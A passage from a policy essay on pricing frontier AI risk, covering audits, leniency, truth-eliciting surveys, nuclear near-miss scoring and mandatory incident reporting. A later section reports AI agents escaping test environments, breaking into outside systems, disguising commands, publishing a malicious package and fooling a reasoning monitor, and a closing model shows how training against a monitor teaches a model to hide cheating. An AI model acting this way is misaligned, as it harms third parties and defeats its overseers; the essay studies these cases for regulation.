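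Random selection also works poorly with so few payers. If a regulator audits one of five developers at random each year, a given developer has a 33 percent chance of going five years without an audit. If the regulator instead audits them in turn, each developer knows after its audit that it won't have another for several years.

With a handful of payers, auditing all of them every year makes more sense. METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic needed only a small team, and even a $10 million audit would cost just 2 percent of a $500 million charge. The auditor can then choose at random which parts of each declaration to check. Suppose a declaration relies on 200 separate inputs and the auditor picks 20 at random. The auditor has a 66 percent chance of picking at least one falsified input if the developer has falsified ten, but only a 10 percent chance if it has falsified one. Auditors should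 therefore always check the few inputs that affect the charge most, and choose the others at random.

Auditors should choose their samples after the developer submits its declaration, since a developer that knows which logs they will read can keep only those logs accurate. Because there are so few developers, auditors and developers' staff may also get to know each other too well. Assigning a different team each year would help, although the pool of qualified evaluators is small.

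### Reduced penalties for coming forward

Some developers will discover their own mistakes, as Anthropic did when it found an eleven-month gap in its bioweapon classifiers. If disclosing the gap had meant paying a charge and a fine, the company's managers would have had a reason to keep quiet or to stop looking for gaps.

The deterrence condition shows how much leniency is needed. A developer that comes forward pays the missing charge S and a reduced fine f. One that stays silent has a chance q of paying S + F. Coming forward is cheaper if

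S + f < q × (S + F), or f < qF − (1 − q)S.

The right-hand side is q times the amount by which the full fine exceeds the minimum needed for deterrence. For a $450 million saving and a 10 percent chance of detection, that minimum is $4.05 billion. If the full fine were set at the minimum, even a small fine for coming forward would make silence cheaper. With a full fine of $5 billion, the reduced fine could be up to $95 million.

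Leniency can also encourage false declarations in the first place. If a developer could always correct its estimate without penalty, it might declare a low figure and correct it only if the regulator became suspicious. Interest on the unpaid charge would remove the benefit of paying late. The reduced fine should be available only until the regulator announces which inputs it will check or an employee reports the problem. A developer that promptly reports an honest error should owe only the unpaid charge and interest.

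Existing AI laws contain only hints of such a system. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer amend its report of a safety incident when it learns more, but neither guarantees a lower fine for doing so. The European Commission has to consider how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine, which should favor a company that corrects itself quickly. New York can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in the disclosure statement it files with the state. A penalty that grows until the developer corrects the record is sensible, but this one comes to only $365,000 a year, and the statement has to cover the company's owners and contact details, not its estimate of risk.

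## Reporting schemes that reward honest estimates

Audits and fines can deter a developer from filing a false test result, but not from slanting a judgment that nobody can disprove. Economists and forecasting researchers have designed payments meant to make honesty the most profitable choice even for such judgments.

### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

The simplest of these payments uses a scoring rule, which compares a forecast with what happened. Under the best-known rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, a forecaster who states a probability q receives a penalty of

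(1 − q)² if the event happens, or q² if it does not.

Brier's rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 20 percent. Stating 20 percent gives an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Stating 5 percent raises it to about 0.18, and stating 40 percent raises it to 0.20. In general, someone who believes p but states q adds (p − q)² to their average penalty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe.

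For very small probabilities, that square is tiny. Suppose a developer believes that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. Declaring 1 in a million saves it $990 million in charges and raises its average penalty by only about one hundred-millionth of a point. To cancel the saving, each point would have to cost about $100 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. A logarithmic rule is more sensitive to small probabilities, but the developer would still have to pay about $13 trillion more after a catastrophe if it had lied than if it had been honest.

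The outcome also arrives too late to reward an estimate, if it arrives at all. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback". After an extinction, there would be nobody to pay or be paid. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking someone how likely a firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, when that same firm will pay them at the end of the quarter. They are paid only if the firm survives, so they earn the most by answering zero, whatever they believe.

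### Trout's insurance program

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes paying for estimates before anyone knows the outcome. Under the AI Disaster Insurance Program, the government would insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers, and developers would pay for this cover in advance. For existential risks, the government could not pay either, but the fee would still work as a corrective tax. The program would run as follows:

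- Every developer that trains a model above a set level of effective compute must take part.
- A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
- At regular intervals, such as once a year, the agency surveys independent experts and the developers themselves. It asks how likely each disaster is within a given time for a model trained with a given amount of compute.
- The agency uses the answers to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
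- A developer pays the fee for each training run, and may start one only if it took part in the latest survey.

The agency could leave out a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. Trout proposes spending the revenue on AI programs in the public interest, including safety research. The government would add money to research projects that developers chose to fund, and would add more to projects with more contributors.

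Trout expects a survey to cost less than having officials inspect every developer. It would also let a developer report what its secrets imply about risk without revealing them. This would be useful, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic redacted to keep it from competitors.

The fee would do less to reward careful developers. Trout criticizes the US government's nuclear indemnity program for charging each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. A fee based on compute has a similar flaw unless the survey also covers safeguards, because two developers with equally large models would owe the same amount even if one was much more careful.

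### Paying for surprisingly common answers

To reward honest answers, Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of respondents will choose each one. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

score = ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ).

Here k is the answer the respondent chose, xₖ is the share of people who chose it, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is the information score, which is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The second term scores the respondent's own predictions, summed over all possible answers j, where pⱼ is the predicted share for answer j. It is zero if the predictions are perfect and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

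Suppose a survey asks about a model's annual risk of catastrophe:

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Information score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in a million | 60% | 50% | −0.18 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 30% | 0.41 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

A respondent who chose the middle answer earns ln(0.3 / 0.2) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If α is 1 and the respondent predicted 60, 20 and 20 percent, they lose 0.03 for the imperfect prediction, so their total score is about 0.37.

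People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the middle answer will therefore expect it to be more common than other people predict, so that answer has the highest expected score. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) confirmed the first part of this reasoning in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked people to flip coins and report the results, and those who reported more heads also predicted that others would report more.

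Prelec showed that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. This result assumes a large group of respondents who start with the same beliefs, update them on their own evidence, and care only about their scores. Experts on AI risk disagree so much that they probably don't start with the same beliefs. Lehmann describes a survey of energy experts that shows what can go wrong. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11 to 25 percent or by more than 50 percent earned high scores, but those who predicted 26 to 50 percent got a negative score. A survey of AI experts who fall into two camps could similarly penalize estimates between the two.

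### What the experiments have found

Frank and colleagues paid people extra for each coin flip they reported as heads. Without the truth serum, 43 percent of the reported flips were tails. When the researchers said that an algorithm would check for honesty and determine a bonus, the share rose to 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from honest reports. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people the score for each answer didn't improve honesty significantly more than the announcement did.

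Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify, and found that most tests of the truth serum also relied on researchers telling participants that honest answers would be rewarded. These tests show that people are more honest when they believe that claim, but reveal little about how they would respond to the formula itself. A developer facing a fee of hundreds of millions of dollars would hire someone to study the formula.

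Later results are less encouraging. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum*, failed to replicate an earlier effect on answers to philosophical questions. Neville and Williams asked 877 people how much they agreed with ten mostly unpopular statements, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. They expected the truth serum to increase agreement, but average agreement fell from 25 to 23 on a scale from 10 to 50. Participants may have tried to please the researchers, or the researchers may have misjudged which answers people were hiding.

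Trout wrote in 2024 that the available studies matched the theory, but called for more tests. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using any of these methods in policy yet. That seems right for the truth serum, especially because the stakes in the experiments were much smaller than a developer's fee.

### Developers with money at stake

A group can coordinate its answers to exploit the formula. Suppose all 100 respondents predict that 1 percent will choose the lowest risk band, but ten of them secretly agree to choose it. Each of the ten earns an information score of ln(10), or 2.3, and loses only about 0.14 for the bad prediction. If they work for developers, they also lower their employers' fees. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward people who report it, and forbid participants from surveying experts just before the official survey.

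Even a developer that acts alone may gain more from a lower fee than from an honest survey answer. Suppose the agency averages 100 answers, and everyone believes the chance of a $10 trillion loss is 50 in a million, which gives a fee of $500 million. A developer that answers zero lowers its fee by $5 million. Trout suggests making the survey payments much larger, but academics won't take part if a bad score could cost them $5 million. Guaranteeing that amount to each of the 100 respondents would cost $500 million, as much as the fee for one training run.

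Trout's other solution, leaving a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee, costs nothing. Trout argues that it puts developers in a prisoner's dilemma. They could all lower their fees by agreeing to understate the risk, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. This makes understatement less likely, but a developer that wants its competitors to pay more has a reason to exaggerate the risk. In a yearly survey of a handful of companies, developers could punish any that broke the agreement, which would make it easier to sustain.

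Trout would also make sure that most respondents are independent experts with no conflict of interest. Their answers would dilute any false ones, but also the private information that the survey is meant to collect from developers. If 95 of 100 respondents are outsiders, five developers that have all seen alarming test results can barely move the median.

The truth serum compares answers with one another, not with the outcome, so it does not penalize errors that respondents share. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups may well have reported their estimates honestly.

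Trout replies that larger payments would encourage respondents to gather information before answering. Lehmann reviews an experiment that gives this some support, using a related method, peer betting. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra work to see a marble drawn from the right box. Those paid based on other participants' answers did more of this work than those paid a fixed amount, though less than those betting on the actual outcome, and the extra work improved accuracy. For AI risk, however, some of the evidence respondents need may not exist yet.

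### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring is easier to explain. An organizer divides forecasters into groups and pays each forecaster according to how closely their estimate matches another group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and answer well does best by looking for the right answer too.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people who forecast things like oil prices, the weather and Covid cases. Some participants were told that prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes, and others that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. On the main measure, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than a third group whose prizes depended on luck. On a second measure, which included the ranges people gave, reciprocal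 scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes. Because the panel was made up of proven forecasters, participants had more reason to aim for the truth than they would have had with a panel of unknown quality.

The method can also handle questions that can never be resolved. Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimate US Covid deaths with and without various policies. They asked forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately, because an ordinary conditional question can mislead. For example, governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are high, so deaths may be higher in places with mask rules even if masks save lives. A risk charge needs the same kind of comparison, between a world with a model and a world without it, and a developer is similarly more likely to release a model that it considers safe. A low forecast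 of harm "if the developer releases the model" could then reflect that choice rather than the model's effect.

Reciprocal scoring works badly for the developer's own estimate. If the developer has seen an alarming test result that the other group doesn't know about, using it moves the developer's estimate away from the group's and lowers the developer's reward. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5 percent. But large teams don't help with a test result that the developer keeps on its own servers, because outsiders can't find it.

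Forecasters can also settle on an easy answer. If they all expect the others to do a quick internet search and report the first plausible number, they can win the prize by doing the same. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, one forecaster who is known to always work hard is enough to prevent this.

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions on AI risk. Hadshar reports that the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts gave a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the experts. If a regulator relied only on the best scorers, a charge based on these answers would fall by more than 90 percent. High reciprocal scores are weak grounds for such a large cut, because the top group contained only five people and a high score may reflect familiarity with other forecasters. The superforecasters outscored the experts because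 they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another.

### Forecasts that testers can check

A regulator can use ordinary scoring rules for questions that will be answered within months. It could ask a developer how likely outside testers are to find a universal jailbreak within a week, or what share of novices will complete a laboratory task with the model's help. Lehmann points out that a scoring rule still rewards honesty if the organizer checks forecasts only some of the time. A regulator could therefore ask for 20 forecasts, choose two at random after the developer has answered, and pay for trials of only those two.

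These probabilities are large enough for affordable penalties to matter. Suppose a developer believes the chance of a jailbreak is 30 percent but would save $50 million in charges by declaring 10 percent. Under Brier's rule, a penalty of $1.25 billion per point cancels the saving, and a large company could pay that. The developer would still gain $12.5 million by declaring 20 percent, because the rule penalizes small lies very little. The regulator could remove that incentive by basing the final charge on the test result and using the forecast only for a provisional charge.

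Turning these answers into a probability of catastrophe is harder. One method, choice-matching, pairs a question whose answer can't be checked with one whose answer can. It sorts people by their answers to the first and pays them partly for how well their group does on the second. This rewards honesty only if respondents believe that the two answers go together. Lehmann describes a Warsaw study that paired support for solar panels with support for planting forests, but only 54 percent of people thought the two went together, and as many as 25 percent thought they were opposed. The link could be just as doubtful for AI, since accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Short-term forecasts are therefore better for checking individual steps in a risk estimate than for checking the total.

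### Letting the developer choose its contract

A regulator may not need to ask developers for a probability at all. Car insurers offer a lower premium to drivers who agree to pay more of the cost of an accident, which appeals most to drivers who think they are unlikely to have one. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed this kind of choice in 1976. A government could offer AI developers a similar menu:

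- a high fee, with the government covering all damage;
- a low fee, with the developer paying the first part of any damage, called its retained liability.

A developer that cares only about its average cost prefers the low fee if

probability of a disaster × retained liability < difference between the fees.

If the fees differ by $10 million and the retained liability is $1 billion, a developer that puts the risk below 1 percent takes the lower fee. Its choice shows whether it believes the risk is above or below that threshold, and it bears part of the cost if it is wrong.

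Catastrophic risk makes a menu of contracts less effective because a developer can't pay more than it has, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the fee is $1 billion for a risk of 1 in 10,000 and $10 million for a risk of 1 in a million. To make developers switch contracts at a risk of 1 in 100,000, the low-fee contract would have to leave them liable for $99 trillion. If the most a developer can lose is $500 billion, it will choose the low fee whenever it believes its risk is below about 1 in 500. Developers who believe their risk is 1 in 10,000 would then choose the same contract as those who believe it is 1 in a million, so their choices wouldn't distinguish them.

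With $500 billion at stake, a $5 million difference between the fees would make developers switch contracts at an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000. The regulator could treat that choice as evidence, but if it raised the charge by hundreds of millions of dollars in response, developers would choose the contract that made them look safe. A menu also reveals only what a developer believes. An overconfident developer will choose the low fee, and so may one close to bankruptcy, because it has little to lose. Menus are more useful for smaller, more frequent losses that a developer can pay for.

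### Paying insiders

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed paying informants out of the fines they help to collect. Extinction Bounties, an advocacy site that wants to use such payments to deter frontier AI development, gives Hanson's formula for the fine:

fine = expected social harm / chance of detection.

The site values each life at $10 million, so a 1 in a million risk of killing all 8.2 billion people is an expected harm of $82 billion. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the fine would be $820 billion. The site acknowledges that fines this large are impossible to impose, and argues that much smaller ones, such as $1 million for an individual, would be enough if informants could claim them repeatedly. Such fines might well deter individuals, but they are as weak against a large company as California's fines.

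For a risk charge, the reward could instead be a share of the money recovered. The US Internal Revenue Service pays informants 15 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. On a $450 million underpayment, that would be $67.5 million to $135 million before counting any fine, more than most employees could earn in a career. If 20 people know that a filing is false and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one does, compared with 14 percent if only three people know. Rewards should work best against false filings that many staff know about, but a developer could respond by letting fewer people see its risk estimates, which would make the estimates worse.

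Informants are less useful against underestimates caused by optimism, because staff who sincerely believe a low estimate have nothing to report. Large rewards could also tempt an employee to delay reporting while the unpaid charge grows. A government could discourage this by reducing the reward for each month that an informant waits, but it would then have to establish when the informant first knew about the underestimate.

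## Checking estimates against near misses

Informants can expose an estimate that a developer knows is false, and near misses can also reveal errors in one that everyone at the company believes. A catastrophe takes several steps. Events that complete only some of them are called precursors, and they are much more common than catastrophes. US nuclear regulators have scored precursors since 1979.

### How the nuclear program scores an event

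In 1978, a review of the Reactor Safety Study recommended making more use of plants' operating records to assess risk. The next year, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the program works like this:

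1. Plants report failures of safety equipment and other unusual events, as federal rules require.
2. Idaho National Laboratory checks each report against a list of criteria and drops about 85 percent of them.
3. An analyst changes the risk model of that particular plant to match what happened. Equipment that broke counts as broken, and everything else keeps its usual chance of failing.
4. The model gives the probability that the event would have led to core damage. If a part was out of order but nothing else went wrong, the model gives the increase in that probability over the time the part was unavailable.
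5. Another analyst checks the result, and the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment on any precursor.

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other generator has a 2 percent chance of failing, and operators then have a 5 percent chance of not restoring power in time, the event scores 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 in 1,000. A 1996 loss of power at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, which also involved generator trouble, scored 2 in 1,000.

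An event that scores at least 1 in a million is a precursor, and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a significant precursor. At some plants, the precursor threshold is higher for events that shut down the reactor, so that routine shutdowns don't count. In 2024, a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor in Louisiana. The fire scored 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so it was not a precursor.

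NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports. Analysts studied 24 of them and found nine precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten years of the program, compared with 149 in the decade covered by an earlier NRC report. The precursor rate showed no significant trend from 2015 to 2024, although it fell at one of the two main reactor types. Emergency generator failures caused 16 precursors in the last three years, tying the record.

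Counting precursors can mislead, because a few of them account for most of the risk. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk. The last significant precursor, which scored 6 in 1,000, was in 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have a badly degraded reactor vessel head, among other problems.

### What near misses revealed about earlier estimates

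The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The first precursor study reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that these implied a 2.3 in 1,000 chance of severe core damage per reactor per year, about 46 times the earlier figure. Part of the gap comes from the difference in definitions, since severe core damage includes accidents that stop short of a full melt.

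One of the worst events was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, started by an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks. It disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems, and the NRC now estimates that it had a 40 percent chance of leading to core damage. A model that assumes those systems fail independently would make losing them all at once look almost impossible.

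For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to 1.6 in 10,000. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures. The two studies used the same selection criteria, but later studies did not, and Sattison warns against inferring overall risk trends from the program's reports. The drop from 149 precursors to 74 may therefore be partly due to changes in method.

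The NRC describes the program as only a "partial check" on the main accident scenarios in its risk models. Analysts know from the event which steps happened, but they still rely on the model for the probabilities of the remaining steps. Some events don't fit the model. In 1990, analysts found 28 precursors and another 53 events that looked potentially significant but were impractical to analyze or lacked enough information. An AI regulator should expect such unanalyzed events to far outnumber the precursors for years.

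### Using modeled risk to set penalties

The NRC also uses these models to decide how closely to supervise a plant. When inspectors find that an operator's poor performance has left equipment in a worse state, staff estimate how much this raised the yearly chance of core damage. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) then assigns a color:

| Color | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
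| --- | --- |
| Green | Up to 1 in a million |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The NRC uses the colors and other performance measures to place each reactor in one of five categories. Reactors in the second category get extra inspections, and those in the fifth must shut down. In its assessment for 2025, the NRC put five reactors in the second category and none in the higher ones.

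So a government can attach legal consequences to the modeled probability of an accident that didn't happen. But each band covers a tenfold range of probabilities, and the usual consequence is more inspection. A charge proportional to the estimate would give companies more reason to dispute the exact figure.

The ratings already cause disputes. In one case, operators restored a reactor's cooling well before the water boiled. The NRC acknowledged that the event had no actual safety consequence but still gave it a preliminary rating above Green, because the automatic backups had been unavailable. Three Mile Island Alert, a critic of the industry, mocks the colors as a "nuclear crayon" in *Confusing Report Card*, its account of two problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings, because the NRC has restricted access to models of individual plants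 since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The NRC (2024) lets operators appeal, but they cannot contest the staff's choice of modeling assumptions, the part they are most likely to dispute, if the staff documented their reasons for rejecting the operator's view. This keeps appeals short, but a court might not accept the same rule for a bill of several hundred million dollars. Staff can switch to a more qualitative method when the usual one doesn't fit the case, but not just because a result seems too high or too low.

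An event can also be dangerous without being the operator's fault. After an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC withdrew a preliminary rating above Green because it could not attribute the failure to the operator's performance. The precursor program still scored the failure at 1 in 100,000 for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other. A charge on AI risk should likewise apply regardless of fault, because the danger is just as real when nobody is to blame, but fines should depend on fault.

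The NRC's goal is to finish each rating within 255 days, by which time an AI developer might have replaced its model.

### How many near misses are too many

A developer's risk estimate implies how often each kind of precursor should happen. If the estimate implies an average of λ precursors a year and they happen independently, the chance of k or more in a year is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

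For an estimate that implies 0.5 precursors a year, this gives:

| Precursors in one year | Chance of that many or more |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

Four precursors are strong evidence that the estimate was too low, while one is very weak evidence. This check is like backtesting a bank's trading model, except that the regulator tests only one step of the estimate.

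A regulator can also check a risk estimate against how serious an event was. If a type of event leads to catastrophe with probability p, and the total risk is R per year, events of that type can't happen more than R / p times a year on average. A developer that declares a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year should therefore have an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe at most once a century on average. If it has one in its first year, either it was very unlucky or its estimate was wrong.

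The absence of events is much weaker evidence. If nothing happens in n years, the upper limit on the yearly rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 5 percent. A decade without a catastrophe and with 20 models in service gives 200 model-years, so the limit is still 1.5 percent per model per year. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 model-years without a catastrophe.

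### The AI incidents of 2026

Several incidents involving AI developers in 2026 could count as precursors. In July, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. Hochberg (2026) recounts in *Fixed or just hidden?* that the agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. About 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators examined. OpenAI realized the agents were its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

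Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The four incidents had a 0.2 percent chance of occurring under an estimate that implied 0.5 a year, if they are counted as independent events. All four happened in tests from the same outside partner, and in each one a configuration error had left the internet connection open. If a regulator therefore counts them as one event with one cause, the chance of seeing at least one is 39 percent. However, four different models took harmful actions once they had access, which is a reason to count the models' behavior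 separately from the open connection. The rules for grouping events should be set before anyone knows which grouping helps the developer.

The count also depends on how thoroughly the developer searches. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million, mostly from tests and training. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four incidents and nothing else as severe.

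Comparing the results of two independent searches gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. If one finds 12, the other finds 10 and six are in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The searches found 16 between them, so they probably missed about four. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, for instance because they rely on the same model. A regulator could also plant fake incidents in the logs and see what share the developer finds.

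METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a collection of incidents drawn from more sources, including public reports, companies' private disclosures, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR gives each incident one rating for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and another for what it did to avoid detection. These ratings measure how badly the agent behaved, not how close it came to causing a catastrophe. An agent that lies about a coding task could get a high rating for deception even if the lie could not have led to anything worse.

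### What an AI event still lacks

To score an AI incident as the NRC scores a reactor event, an analyst needs to know which steps remained and how likely each one was. Anthropic measured some of this by rerunning its models from points partway through the incidents. One unreleased model had stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it kept going in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

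Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

Nobody has comparable figures for what would happen after that. Suppose a model with accidental internet access continues its attack 80 percent of the time, and monitors miss 25 percent of attacks. If an undetected attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing into a catastrophe, the event scores

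0.8 × 0.25 × 0.0001 = 2 in 100,000,

which would make it a precursor by the NRC's standard. If that last chance is 1 in 10 million, the event scores 2 in 100 million and doesn't count. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, which supports a low figure but doesn't say how low.

The NRC avoids part of this problem by scoring events against core damage instead of deaths. Core damage is serious, and engineers can define it precisely without modeling where the radiation goes. An AI regulator could also score incidents against an event that comes before the final harm. For example, it could use what METR calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large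 one from an active investigation. Experts could agree on how close an incident came to a rogue deployment even if they disagreed about how often one would lead to catastrophe.

An AI regulator would also need a standard model of each developer's safeguards, the failure rate of each safeguard, and a record of how often AI models were in a position to cause an incident. AI systems change much faster than reactors, so failure rates measured on one AI model may not apply to its successor.

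### What developers have to report

Most of the data would have to come from mandatory reports, and current AI laws ask mainly about harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
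- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can cover a near miss. Anthropic's four incidents injured nobody, and the company says its models never tried to hide evidence of their actions, so SB 53 may not have required it to report any of them. New York's law will shorten the deadline to 72 hours. In Europe, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident also centers on actual harm, although the code of practice calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

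Nuclear plants must report equipment failures even if nobody was in danger at the time. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties for not reporting. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". An AI law could similarly require a report whenever a model leaves its test environment or a safeguard stops working, even if no harm results.

### Correcting past charges

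Once a regulator has these reports, it can use them for a retrospective adjustment. One simple rule treats the developer's estimate as if it were a few years of past experience:

corrected rate = (a + precursors observed) / (b + years observed).

Here b is the number of years of experience the estimate is worth, and a is b times the yearly rate of precursors it implied. Suppose the developer's estimate implied 0.5 precursors a year, the regulator counts it as four years of experience, and four precursors happen in the next year. The corrected rate is (2 + 4) / (4 + 1) = 1.2, so a $500 million charge becomes $1.2 billion and the developer owes another $700 million. After a year with no precursors, the charge would fall to $400 million. If the regulator counted the estimate as 20 years of experience, the charge after four precursors would rise only to about $670 million. The regulator should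 give more weight to estimates that outside evaluators have confirmed.

This assumes that total risk rises in proportion to precursors, which won't be true if the developer has fixed the cause. The adjustment should therefore apply fully to the period before the fix. When a safeguard turns out to have been missing, as Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were for eleven months, the regulator can recalculate the charge for those months.

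Such an adjustment gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. If four precursors happen each year and a developer finds 80 percent of them, it will report about three. If it finds 10 percent, it will report an average of 0.4, close to its estimate of 0.5. Under this adjustment, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could have raised its charge but not lowered it.

The regulator can reduce this temptation by requiring a minimum search and charging developers who search poorly as if they had found more. It can also spread part of the adjustment across the industry, since one company's incident often reveals a risk that its competitors share. If five developers split the extra $700 million equally, the one that reported the incidents would owe $140 million. But that developer would also gain less by preventing the next incident, so the regulator should not spread the whole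 amount.

### Protecting reports without rewarding concealment

Aviation has dealt with the same problem since the 1970s. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. In 1976, the government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA can't punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

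A regulator could give AI company staff the same protection. But voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. The regulator would still need mandatory reports to count precursors for the charge, and could use protected reports to find incidents the developer left out. After a protected report, the developer should pay the adjustment but not a fine, in line with the reduced penalties for companies that come forward.

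AI models may also learn to hide their own near misses. Hochberg models what happens when a developer trains a model by withholding its reward each time a monitor catches it cheating. The model does better by hiding its cheating than by cheating openly if

chance of catching open cheating − chance of catching hidden cheating > cost of hiding it.

Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of hidden cheating. Undetected cheating earns a reward of 1 and detected cheating earns 0. Hiding the cheating subtracts 0.1 in either case, and cheating itself subtracts a negligible amount. Open cheating then earns 0.1 on average and hidden cheating earns 0.6. On tasks the model can't solve honestly, it learns to hide its cheating, and the monitor's alarms fall by two thirds even though the model cheats just as often. A regulator that counted the alarms as precursors would cut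 the developer's charge.

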